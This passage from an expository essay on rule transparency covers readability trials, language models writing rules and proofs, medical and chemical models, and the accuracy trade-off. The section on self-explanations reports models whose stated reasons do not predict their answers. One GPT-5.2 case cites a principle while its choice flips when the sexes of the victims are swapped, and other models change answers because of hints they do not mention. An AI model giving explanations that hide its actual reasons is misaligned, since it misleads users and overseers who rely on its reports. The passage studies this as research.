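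With smaller differences, the count becomes unreliable. In the family-tree experiment, about half the students saw great-grandparent defined by eight rules with 24 conditions in all, while the rest saw three rules with five conditions. Muggleton and colleagues expected the short version to be easier. It gave a marginal advantage (p = 0.09) only when the labels were meaningless and students had to name the relation after answering the questions. The eight rules follow an obvious pattern, listing every combination of "father" and "mother" over three generations, and a reader who sees the pattern hardly needs to read them all.

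Ancestor was by far the hardest relation, though it never took more than four rules and six conditions. The 78 students averaged 4.2 on ancestor and 6.2 on great-grandparent. The definition of ancestor is recursive, meaning that one of its rules refers to the relation it is defining. To apply it, a reader has to keep track of how many times the rule has called itself, and the length of the program doesn't reflect that work.

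Even very short statements can differ in how hard they are to understand. Muggleton's teaching notes use a theory by Johnson-Laird, who thought that people understand a statement by imagining the situations in which it is true. "Spots and mould" is true in only one situation, while "If spots, then mould" is true in three: a plant with both, a plant with neither, and a plant with mould but no spots. On this theory, the second statement puts three times the load on a reader's memory, although both have the same number of conditions.

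Fürnkranz (2024) argues in lecture slides that longer rules are often more intuitive. Rule learners tend to add whichever condition excludes the most wrong cases and stop as soon as the rule is good enough. The resulting rule is short but may leave out features that people associate with the category, as in the three-condition rule for purple seed stain. A longer rule that covers the same plants and also mentions the purple seeds would be just as accurate on them and easier for a pathologist to recognise.

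Fürnkranz, Tomáš Kliegr and Heiko Paulheim tested part of this idea in *On Cognitive Preferences* (2018), using about 3,000 judgements from people recruited online. The participants compared rules of different lengths and said which they found more plausible. They showed no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains they slightly preferred longer ones.

People can find a rule plausible without understanding it, and their preference for longer rules may partly be an error. Adding a condition to a description cannot increase the number of cases that fit it, but people often judge a detailed description to be more likely than a vague one, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A designer who lengthened rules to please readers might therefore make them more convincing but no easier to apply.

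Rule counts are also hard to compare when the rules are of different kinds. Towell and Shavlik's nine promoter rules are surely easier to grasp than the 322 that subset search produced from the same sort of network. But five of the nine are weighted sums, and a biologist might find twenty plain if-then rules easier to understand, though it would take a trial with biologists to find out.

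## Opaque systems that write explicit rules

In most of those trials, people studied rules that a rule learner had produced. Language models can write such rules too, although they are neural networks with billions of weights. A current model can take the table of bean plants, state the two blight rules, turn them into a Python program and explain them to a grower. It belongs on both sides of the old division, because a person can apply its rules by hand even though nobody can read its weights as a decision procedure.

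The division fails because "transparent" can describe a system, its output, or the explanation it generates of its own behaviour. ID3 and backpropagation are both short, explicit procedures, but ID3 produces an explicit tree and backpropagation produces a table of weights. A language model is opaque, yet its output can be a program, a rule list or a proof. It can also generate explanations of its own behaviour on request, which neither ID3 nor a perceptron can do, but those explanations may be false.

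Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that they came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI also released a document in which the model reconstructed how it had found the proofs, based on reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. Outsiders could therefore check the proofs but not the model's account of how it found them.

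### Writing a program or predicting the answer

François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, allows a fairly direct comparison between systems that write a rule and systems that only give an answer. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how each input becomes its output, then make the same change to a new input. In an invented example, the output is always the largest shape in the input, recoloured red.

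A solver that uses induction writes a program that turns each example input into its output, then runs that program on the new input grid. A solver that uses transduction predicts the output grid directly from the examples and the new input, without writing a rule. A person can read the program that induction produces, and a computer can test it on the examples, but sometimes the solver finds no program that fits. Transduction always gives an answer, but it produces no program to read or test.

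In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of solver from the same language model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. They first wrote 100 Python programs by hand, each of which solved one ARC puzzle and could generate new inputs for it. Other language models then varied and recombined these programs to make 100,000 new puzzles with known solutions. One copy of Llama learned to write the program for a puzzle, and another learned to write the output grid. The researchers tested them on 400 public ARC puzzles, with two tries at each.

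For their strongest system, the team wrote 60 more programs, collected about 400,000 training puzzles and used much more computation during the test. A combined solver tried induction first and used transduction only if no program fitted the examples. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Training puzzles | Induction | Transduction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, described by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
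| 100,000, described by GPT-4 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 26.5 |
| About 400,000, with more computation | 38.0 | 43.0 | 56.8 |

The average person solved 60.2% of these puzzles and the best person 97.8%.

In the smaller experiments, the two kinds of solver mostly solved different puzzles. In the first row of the table, their scores add up to 24.6% and the combined solver reached 19.5%, so their correct answers can have overlapped on only about 5% of the puzzles. Li and colleagues trained many solvers from different random starting points. Solvers of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, whereas solvers of different kinds did not, so luck in training does not explain the difference. ID3 and the network that learned to pronounce English had agreed far more often.

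For the strongest system, the same subtraction gives an overlap of up to 24% of the puzzles, more than half of what either method solved. The two methods may therefore have become more similar as they improved.

Programs did better on puzzles about counting, and direct prediction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. This is roughly what the older experiments would suggest, since rules over single pixels worked poorly for recognising a cat. A program could still fit all the examples with the wrong rule, just as two different rules fit all seven bean plants. About 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples gave a wrong answer on the new grid.

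Combining induction and transduction soon became standard. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's ARC competition, reports that the best entries using only one method scored around 40% and that all the top scores came from entries using both. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which covers a harder successor to the original test, still sorts learned approaches to the puzzles into induction, transduction and hybrids.

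A general-purpose language model may propose a rule in its written reasoning, try it on the examples, change it, and then write the final grid without running any program. People can therefore no longer tell from a correct grid whether an explicit rule produced it.

### Searching for programs with a language model

When a computer can score proposed programs automatically, a language model can be useful even if most of its proposals are bad. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind built FunSearch on this principle and described it in *Nature* in December 2023. FunSearch keeps a collection of programs, shows a language model some of the best ones, and asks for an improved version. It runs the result and adds it to the collection if it works. After perhaps a million proposals, some of the programs are very good.

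One of the problems FunSearch worked on can be explained with the card game Set. Each card has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and FunSearch found a collection of 512 with no set, when the largest known before had 496.

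The language model wrote a short function that gives each card a priority, rather than list the 512 cards directly. A fixed program then goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a set. If the values of each feature are 0, 1 and 2, the function gives a high priority to cards with no 0s, and a higher one when the values in certain mirrored positions match. The researchers studied the function and its output and worked out a direct description of the collection as four groups of 128 cards. The first group, for instance, contains the half of the 256 cards without 0s that match in at least two of three particular pairs of positions.

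They learned something more general from another program, which built a structure that mathematicians use to make large collections of this kind. Reading the code, they noticed a symmetry that nobody had told FunSearch to look for. The positions fell into four groups of three, and rotating the positions within any group left the structure unchanged. The team then restricted the search to symmetrical structures, which are far fewer, and found larger ones. These raised the known lower bound on the factor by which the collections grow with each added feature, from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

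People therefore did better after reading what a machine had written, as Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires. But the readers were the experts who had built the system, and nobody compared them with experts who had not seen the code.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same method to whole programs. One of its products helps to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

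−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the machine with the highest score is the best choice. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The other two add up to least when c equals m, so the formula also favours machines on which the job would use up processor and memory at the same rate. A machine that runs out of memory first has processor capacity left over that no job can use. A job that would take half of each gives a score of −3, while one that would take 80% of the processor and 20% of the memory gives −5.25.

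Google had an opaque alternative, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. DeepMind reported that the formula performed better than the network, and that engineers also preferred it because they could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

Some programs from such a search are less enlightening. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for such matrices, which dates from 1969. Anyone can confirm by algebra that it works, but reading its 48 products of weighted sums gives little idea of why 48 are enough.

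### Whether a stated rule predicts the model's answers

Someone can use the data-centre formula without knowing anything about the language model that wrote it, because the formula is the whole decision procedure. When a model gives a reason for its own answer, the procedure that produced the answer is still in the weights, and the reason is a claim about that procedure that may be false.

One way to test such a claim is to check whether it predicts what the model does. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that describes how it handles requests involving discrimination. A statement that it refuses them is consistent with its behaviour only if the model does refuse such requests. This is the fidelity test for extracted rules, applied to the model's own statement.

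Early results were poor even when the model only had to apply a rule it had already stated. In 2023 Linlu Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was good at proposing rules for several kinds of puzzle when an ordinary program then applied them, but often made mistakes when it applied the rules itself. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models defined concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often failed to use them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a verse with a word that did not rhyme.

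Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, got a more favourable result from GPT-4. They showed it sets of objects that differed in size, colour and shape, and told it which ones were "wudsy", an invented word. Before labelling each new set, GPT-4 had to state the rule it had inferred. For 34 hidden rules that needed only "and", "or" and "not", its labels agreed with its stated rule on 96.3% of objects.

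After the last set, the rule GPT-4 stated was equivalent to the hidden rule in only 15 of the 34 cases, although GPT-4 labelled about 93% of the later objects correctly, much the same as people. When the hidden rule was "blue or small", GPT-4 settled on "small triangles and small rectangles", which fit 70% of the labels it had seen. It never found the right rule in 78 harder cases, which involved comparisons such as "larger than a blue object". A rule can therefore describe a model's answers faithfully and still describe the world poorly, as some of the rules extracted from networks did.

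Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the high agreement is that the rule and the labels come from a common representation inside GPT-4. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so it may have followed what it had just written. Their results partly support this, because asking for a rule changed the labels. For the simpler rules, GPT-4's accuracy on later sets was 98.7% when it only had to label objects and 93.4% when it also had to state a rule. Even if a model follows the rule it states, that rule may not describe how it labels objects when it isn't asked for one.

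Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test that separates the explanation from the answer it has to predict. A model received a description of a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and gave an answer with an explanation. Five other models then predicted what it would answer for a similar person who differed in at most two features. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

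(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, for a score of 30%.

The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets. Explanations helped for every model, so they contain information about how a model decides, but they achieved only 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. Larger models gave better explanations within some families of small models, but the leading commercial models showed no clear trend.

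Some explanations were misleading. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even though they had the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

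That example was not typical, though it looks like an attempt to conceal a preference for saving women. In the income prediction task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues concluded that models mostly had trouble describing their use of the most relevant features.

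They also found that a model's own explanations predicted its answers better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. They took this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about general self-descriptions. A model's answers about itself scored +0.24 as predictors of its measured behaviour, while other models' answers about themselves scored +0.35. Its answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour about as well as its answers about itself. The models' answers seemed to reflect how AI systems tend to behave, but not how the models differed from one another, and the largest did no better than smaller ones at describing those differences.

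The two results are compatible if a model has some access to the reasons for a particular decision but little access to its general habits. This is a guess, because the tasks were also very different. If it is correct, it would disappoint someone who wants rules from a network, because a rule set has to describe general behaviour.

Training can improve the reasons a model gives. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added a hint, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice questions. In earlier work, models had often changed their answer because of a hint without mentioning it. In the new experiment, models learned to predict whether the hint would change the answer, but only after training on that specific task. *Strangers to Themselves* notes that training a model on records of its own behaviour also changes the behaviour,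 so the description may be accurate only for the model as it was before training.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Readers can rely on a proof written in Lean without trusting the model that wrote it, because a checking program confirms that each step follows from what came before. Scientific American reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can "blow up", giving infinite speeds. It added that certification in Lean nearly guarantees that such a proof is correct.

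People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (in the newsletter Popular AI, 2026) pointed out about a later result. If someone had defined "algorithm" too loosely, Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the proof. Every step of such a proof is explicit and verified, which is more than Michalski asked of a soybean rule, yet perhaps nobody understands the proof.

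The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 is an example. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), the model's algorithm solves SAT with three-part clauses in time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), where n is the number of variables. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand, check and present the result, and he recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

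Impagliazzo was better prepared than almost anyone to read the proof, but he described the first version as completely unreadable, according to 许悦 (Xu Yue, 2026) in the China Science Daily article *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. The group wrote a more accessible version before the announcement. It also planned a fully human-readable proof, with review meetings online by the end of the year and in person in 2027. Lance Fortnow records in his post *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers produced simpler proofs within days.

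Experts have had similar trouble with other results. Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem about quantum games in 2016, and an OpenAI model later proved the stronger form. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it. He could already see that it starts where his own paper left off. *Even more on AI and math* describes a harder case, an AI proof that settled one of its author's open problems. The proof was well written on the surface, but it introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition. The author thought most human mathematicians would have stopped at some point and looked for something simpler.

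Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests why such proofs are hard to read. For his 1980s doctoral thesis on how people understand programs, he built a system that replaced familiar patterns in a program with their names. He proposes that a proof is easier to understand when it is short relative to a library of ideas that its readers already share, where using an idea from the library adds almost nothing to the length. An AI can make a proof longer than necessary by repeating the same reasoning in several places instead of defining and naming it once.

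This is the same effect that reduced "at least 10 of 20" to a single rule when the language allowed counting. It also has the same limits, since length did not explain why students found the definition of "ancestor" difficult, and Letovsky accepts that there may be other criteria. But his account fits the events of October. The simpler proofs of the refutation show that the first version was harder than the theorem required, so its obscurity came at least partly from how the model wrote it.

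Conferences have to decide what to do with papers whose authors may not understand them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI tools that let people solve important open problems without understanding the problems, their area or why anyone cares about them. The organisers did not want speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. They also worried that submissions would rise to perhaps 1,200 to 1,600, from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. STOC's public list shows 1,665, even though the new rules limit each author to five.

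STOC now requires every submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Its *Author Video Instructions* ask for evidence that the authors themselves understand it, including the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties they overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

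Like the reading tests that Muggleton and colleagues gave to students, the video tests whether a person understands the material, instead of inferring understanding from the form of a text. It is a much looser test, because the students had to answer new questions about the rules, while an author can choose what to explain and rehearse it. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow expects the video rule to confirm that at least one author understands each paper, and thinks reviewers could easily recognise a script written by AI. He also worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt authors who are not native speakers of English.

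## Whether transparency should decide between equally accurate models

If a set of rules and a neural network predict equally well, most people would choose the rules. Advocates of rule learning have relied on that preference since the 1980s, usually without setting out the argument for it, which has five premises:

1. The two models predict equally well on the cases where people will use them.
2. The rules are the procedure that actually produces the predictions.
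3. The people who have to use or check the model can understand the rules.
4. Understanding the rules helps those people do something that matters to them.
5. The rules have no other cost that outweighs this benefit.

If all five premises are true, people should choose the rules, because they gain transparency without giving anything up. In this argument, transparency is only a tie-breaker, not a reason to accept worse predictions. Any of the premises can be false, and several were in doubt in the pneumonia project that people now often cite in favour of readable models.

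### What counts as a tie

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients from 78 American hospitals and tested them on 4,352 others. About 11% of the patients had died. The models included a neural network, a set of if-then rules and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings and converts the total into a probability.

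For each model, the team counted the deaths among patients the model predicted would survive. When this group made up about 30% of all patients, fewer than 1.5% of its members had died, whichever model was used. When it made up between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The team calculated that a study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to detect a difference between logistic regression and another model.

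In a group of 1,300 patients, a difference of one percentage point is 13 deaths, so the models are not clearly tied. The size of the difference also depends on the measure. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the same patients and reported that neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. On another set of pneumonia records the gap was much larger, 0.86 against 0.77. AUC covers patients at every level of risk, while the 1997 comparison concentrated on those who seemed safest, because doctors might send them home.

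Ordinary accuracy would have been a worse guide than either. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) varied the penalty for classifying a patient as low-risk when that patient then died, relative to the penalty for the opposite mistake. Each penalty gave a different set of rules, and the table includes three of them.

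| Relative penalty | Accuracy | Patients called low-risk | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 4,305 | 422 (9.8%) |
| 10 | 73.6% | 2,926 | 88 (3.0%) |
| 30 | 44.6% | 1,521 | 15 (1.0%) |

The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low-risk. The rules that achieved this misclassified more than half of all patients, mostly by labeling survivors high-risk. The most accurate rules classified almost everyone as low-risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died.

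Models with the same error rate can put different people in danger. Cooper and colleagues compared five of their models, each of which predicted survival for about 30% of the patients. For 31 patients who died, at least one model had predicted survival. In 12 of these cases only one model was wrong, and in just one case all five were. Choosing a model for its readability would therefore have changed which patients a hospital sent home by mistake.

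An advocate of rules can answer these objections by choosing a measure that suits the decision, stating in advance how large a difference would matter, and collecting enough cases to rule out a difference of that size. Medical researchers do the same in non-inferiority trials, which compare a cheaper or gentler treatment with the standard one.

A harder problem is that the test cases may differ from the cases where people will use the model. Every patient in the pneumonia records had been in hospital, but the point of the project was to decide who could stay at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore had to assume that a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home, an assumption they could not test on hospital records.

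### How readable the pneumonia rules were

The rule sets in the 1997 pneumonia study were nearly as large as the network, measured by the number of items a reader would have to go through. The six sets had on average 204 rules and 475 conditions each, and the longest had 427 rules. The network had about 600 weights.

Individual rules were easy to read. One predicted death for a patient with systolic blood pressure of 60 or below. But several rules could apply to the same patient and give conflicting predictions. The program then added up the strengths of the rules for each prediction and chose the one with the larger total. A doctor could therefore understand a rule perfectly and still not know whether it would determine the prediction for a particular patient.

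These rules satisfied the second premise, if the strengths and the voting procedure count as part of them. The rules were the model itself, so the doubts about fidelity that apply to rules extracted from a network did not arise. The trials with readers give little reason to expect that doctors could have understood 204 rules at once.

The project had a more readable model that contained no rules, a logistic regression with nine findings and ten numbers. The regression's error rate was within the same one-point range, and the team had made a preliminary version that doctors could use on paper. Transparency can therefore be a reason to choose a short weighted sum over a long list of rules.

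But people can benefit from a rule set without understanding all of it. A chemist may get an idea from one rule, and a doctor may spot a dangerous one. Examples like these are the main support for the fourth premise.

### Rules as chemical knowledge

In drug research, chemists want models to predict which compounds will work, but they also want to know why those compounds work. Hirst, King and Sternberg (1994), in *Quantitative structure-activity relationships by neural networks and inductive logic programming. II*, compared three methods on triazines, compounds that block an enzyme cells need to make DNA. They split the compounds into six parts and tested the methods on each part after training on the other five. Neural networks, inductive logic programming (ILP) and linear regression did not differ significantly in accuracy. The researchers recommended ILP because it produced understandable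 rules about how the drugs interact with the enzyme. The three methods had also shown no significant difference in earlier tests on another family of drugs, the pyrimidines.

King, Sternberg and Srinivasan (1995), in *Relating Chemical Activity to Structure*, compared an ILP program, Golem, with regression and a decision tree on the same two families. They measured how well each method ranked the drugs by strength, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. On 55 pyrimidines, Golem scored 0.68, regression 0.65 and the tree 0.50. On 186 triazines, the tree scored 0.53, regression 0.45 and Golem 0.43. None of the differences was statistically significant.

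All the pyrimidines have the same core, with chemical groups attached at positions 3, 4 and 5. According to one of Golem's nine rules, drug A blocks the enzyme more strongly than drug B if:

- the group at A's position 3 is polar and fairly small, and scores 0 as a hydrogen-bond donor and as a pi-acceptor (a group that draws in certain electrons);
- A has something other than hydrogen at position 4;
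- B has only hydrogen at position 5.

King and colleagues inferred from such rules that positions 3 and 5 are partly buried in a water-repelling part of the enzyme, and crystals of the enzyme with a drug attached confirmed this. Crystallographers had published such structures in the 1980s, so chemists could already have known what the rules showed. The match is still useful evidence that the program can find real chemistry. But no such crystals existed for the triazines, so nobody could check those rules in the same way.

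Later work on mutagenicity, a chemical's tendency to cause genetic mutations, produced a rule that did seem to be new. Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues (1996), in *Theories for mutagenicity*, studied 230 compounds of a type found in car exhaust. Chemists had already separated them into 188 that suited regression and 42 that did not. The network, the regression and the tree each used four features, two of which chemists had devised specially for these compounds. The ILP program, Progol, used the other two features and a description of each molecule's atoms and bonds. A second version also had definitions of general chemical concepts, such as a benzene ring.

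| Method | Accuracy on 188 compounds | Accuracy on 42 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89% | 69% |
| Linear regression | 89% | 67% |
| Decision tree | 88% | 83% |
| Progol with atoms and bonds | 82% | 83% |
| Progol with chemical definitions as well | 88% | 83% |
| Always choosing the commoner class | 66% | 69% |

On the 188 compounds, Progol matched the network's accuracy only when it was given the chemical definitions. On the other 42, Progol was more accurate, so transparency was not needed to choose between them. The network did no better there than a program that called every compound inactive. Progol got seven compounds right that the network got wrong, and the network got one right that Progol got wrong.

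Progol's theory for the 42 compounds was a single rule about a double bond next to a five-atom ring. Srinivasan and colleagues called this a new "structural alert", a feature chemists use to identify likely mutagens. They suggested that the double bond stabilises the ring, giving the molecule more time to reach its target.

The decision tree was just as accurate on these compounds but used a completely different rule. King and colleagues report that it called a compound active if its hydrophobicity, or tendency to avoid water, was below 1.195. They preferred Progol's rule because a chemist can picture the structure, but that doesn't make it the true explanation. Rejecting the network for its lack of transparency still leaves two models, and 42 compounds are too few to decide between them. A chemist could make and test new compounds that fit one rule but not the other, so the rules are useful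 for choosing an experiment even if one of them turns out to be wrong.

Ties in accuracy are still common in this field. Helma, Schöning and colleagues (2021) tested neural networks and four other kinds of method on 8,290 compounds in *A Comparison of Nine Machine Learning Mutagenicity Models*, and all the models were between 80% and 85% accurate. Laboratories that run the same mutagenicity test disagree about as often as the models were wrong. When the labels are this unreliable, a better model may not have a higher measured accuracy.

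Chemists have nevertheless moved from structural alerts towards deep learning. *From QSAR to deep learning* explains that the older models are interpretable but often fail on compounds unlike those in their training data. Models that score equally on familiar compounds may therefore differ in accuracy on unfamiliar ones, so a chemist who mostly works with unfamiliar compounds may be able to choose between them on accuracy alone.

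### The asthma rule

The rule learner in the pneumonia project produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took it to the doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble and get help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

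A model that predicts deaths from these records should assign a low risk to asthma patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might send asthma patients home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

The neural networks were the team's most accurate models, but the team decided not to use them on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that they could have dealt with the asthma problem, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients. They were more worried about similar problems they did not know about. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually intensive care, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

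Sceptics can point out that the team knew about the underlying flaw without having to read a rule. The 1995 paper on the rule learner warned that its data came only from hospital patients and that low-risk patients might do worse at home. But this warning was about patients in general and did not indicate that those with asthma were in danger, whereas the rule gave the doctors something specific to recognise.

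Another objection is that people can test a network without reading its weights. The team could have given the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predicted risks. Doing this for each of the 46 findings would have taken little time and might have turned up other suspicious patterns. The check would have been incomplete, because there are also 1,035 pairs of findings and many larger combinations. Still, a readable model has a smaller advantage over an opaque model that somebody has tested carefully, and that is the comparison that matters.

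The rule learner also missed some patterns in the records. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the same patients, with a curve for each finding and a few extra terms for pairs of findings. The model had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. Its curves showed that chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma. Caruana also mentions heart disease, and thinks the old network had probably learned about both chest pain and heart disease. The rule learner had no rules for either, so anyone relying on its rules to find the network's faults would have missed them.

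Whether such a pattern is a mistake depends on how people use the prediction. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want a model to reflect the fact that asthma patients usually survive. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to those patients if it treated them less intensively. The asthma rule is therefore correct for the insurer but dangerous for the hospital. This difference can't be detected by measuring accuracy on past records, but someone who knows the model's purpose and can read the rule may notice it.

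### London's defence of opaque tools

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should not insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. Trials justify these treatments. London also pointed out that medicine has a long record of plausible theories that proved wrong, so a convincing explanation can be less reliable than a good test. On this view, a hospital should check whether a model is accurate and whether using it helps patients, and does not need an explanation of how the model reaches its results.

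This seriously challenges the premise that understanding serves a purpose, at least for a doctor who only needs a reliable answer. It does not support using the pneumonia network as it stood. The network had passed a test on old records, but the equivalent of a drug trial would be one in which doctors use the model to make decisions. Cooper and colleagues had proposed such a trial, in which only some doctors would have access to a model. If patients did at least as well with the model and more of them stayed at home, that would be evidence in its favour.

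But the trial could have harmed asthma patients if the model sent them home. By reading the rules, the team found the danger before any patient was exposed to it. A trial might also be too small to detect harm to an uncommon group, because better results for everyone else could hide it.

The comparison with drugs is also weak because aspirin's effect on the body is much the same from one hospital to another, while the pattern in the pneumonia records depended on how hospitals treated asthma patients at the time. If hospitals changed that treatment, the model could become wrong even if its weights stayed the same. London's argument is most persuasive for a tool that has passed a trial in the setting where doctors will use it, and whose results somebody keeps checking.

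### What readable rules can cost

Useful rules can still have drawbacks that accuracy doesn't measure. A bank that publishes its rules for detecting fraud makes them easier to evade. A company may lose money if competitors can copy its model. Good readable models also often take more work to build. In the pneumonia project, experts divided each measurement by hand into medically meaningful ranges so that logistic regression could use it.

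Seeing how a model works may also make people worse at spotting its mistakes. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates but less able to notice and correct its large errors on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information.

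The drawbacks of transparency vary with the use. The risk that people will evade a model they understand matters for fraud but hardly at all for pneumonia, because patients have little reason to disguise their blood pressure. Losing secrecy harms the company that owns a model, but someone whose freedom depends on that model may reasonably give this harm little weight.

### How often a readable model can tie

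If readable models were always less accurate, transparency would never have to decide between equally accurate models. The statistician Leo Breiman came close to saying they are in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), where he wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He compared single decision trees with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. On soybean diseases, the forest was wrong 5.7% of the time and the single tree 8.6%. On printed letters, the error rates were 3.4% and 12.4%. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to work out why the model succeeds, because an inaccurate model may give a misleading picture of nature however easy it is to read.

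The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called the necessary trade-off between accuracy and transparency a myth in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. One of her examples is a short rule list that predicts whether people arrested in a Florida county will be arrested again within two years. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula. Readers can see that the list counts youth and being male against a person, and they can object to that.

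Breiman and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. Breiman built his trees with a method that, like ID3, chooses one test at a time without revising earlier choices, so they were not necessarily the best trees of their size. Rudin's claim is mainly about data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, and she accepts that raw images are different. One of her main arguments also builds on Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death.

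A Rashomon set consists of the models in a given class whose accuracy is close to the best. Suppose the bean grower now has records of 800 plants, 100 for each combination of signs, and the signs are less reliable than before.

| Signs present | Plants with blight, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Spots, wet month and mould | 90 |
| Spots and wet month | 80 |
| Spots and mould | 80 |
| Wet month and mould | 52 |
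| Spots only | 48 |
| Wet month only | 20 |
| Mould only | 20 |
| None | 10 |

The most accurate rule picks the commoner outcome in each row. It predicts blight for the first four rows, which amounts to "at least two of the three signs", and is right about 604 plants, or 75.5%. Changing the answer for "wet month and mould" loses only four plants, because 52 of those plants had blight and 48 did not. The same is true of "spots only". If the grower accepts anything within one percentage point of the best, four of the 256 possible rules qualify:

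- at least two of the three signs (75.5%);
- spots, plus at least one other sign (75.0%);
- spots, or both of the other signs (75.0%);
- spots (74.5%).

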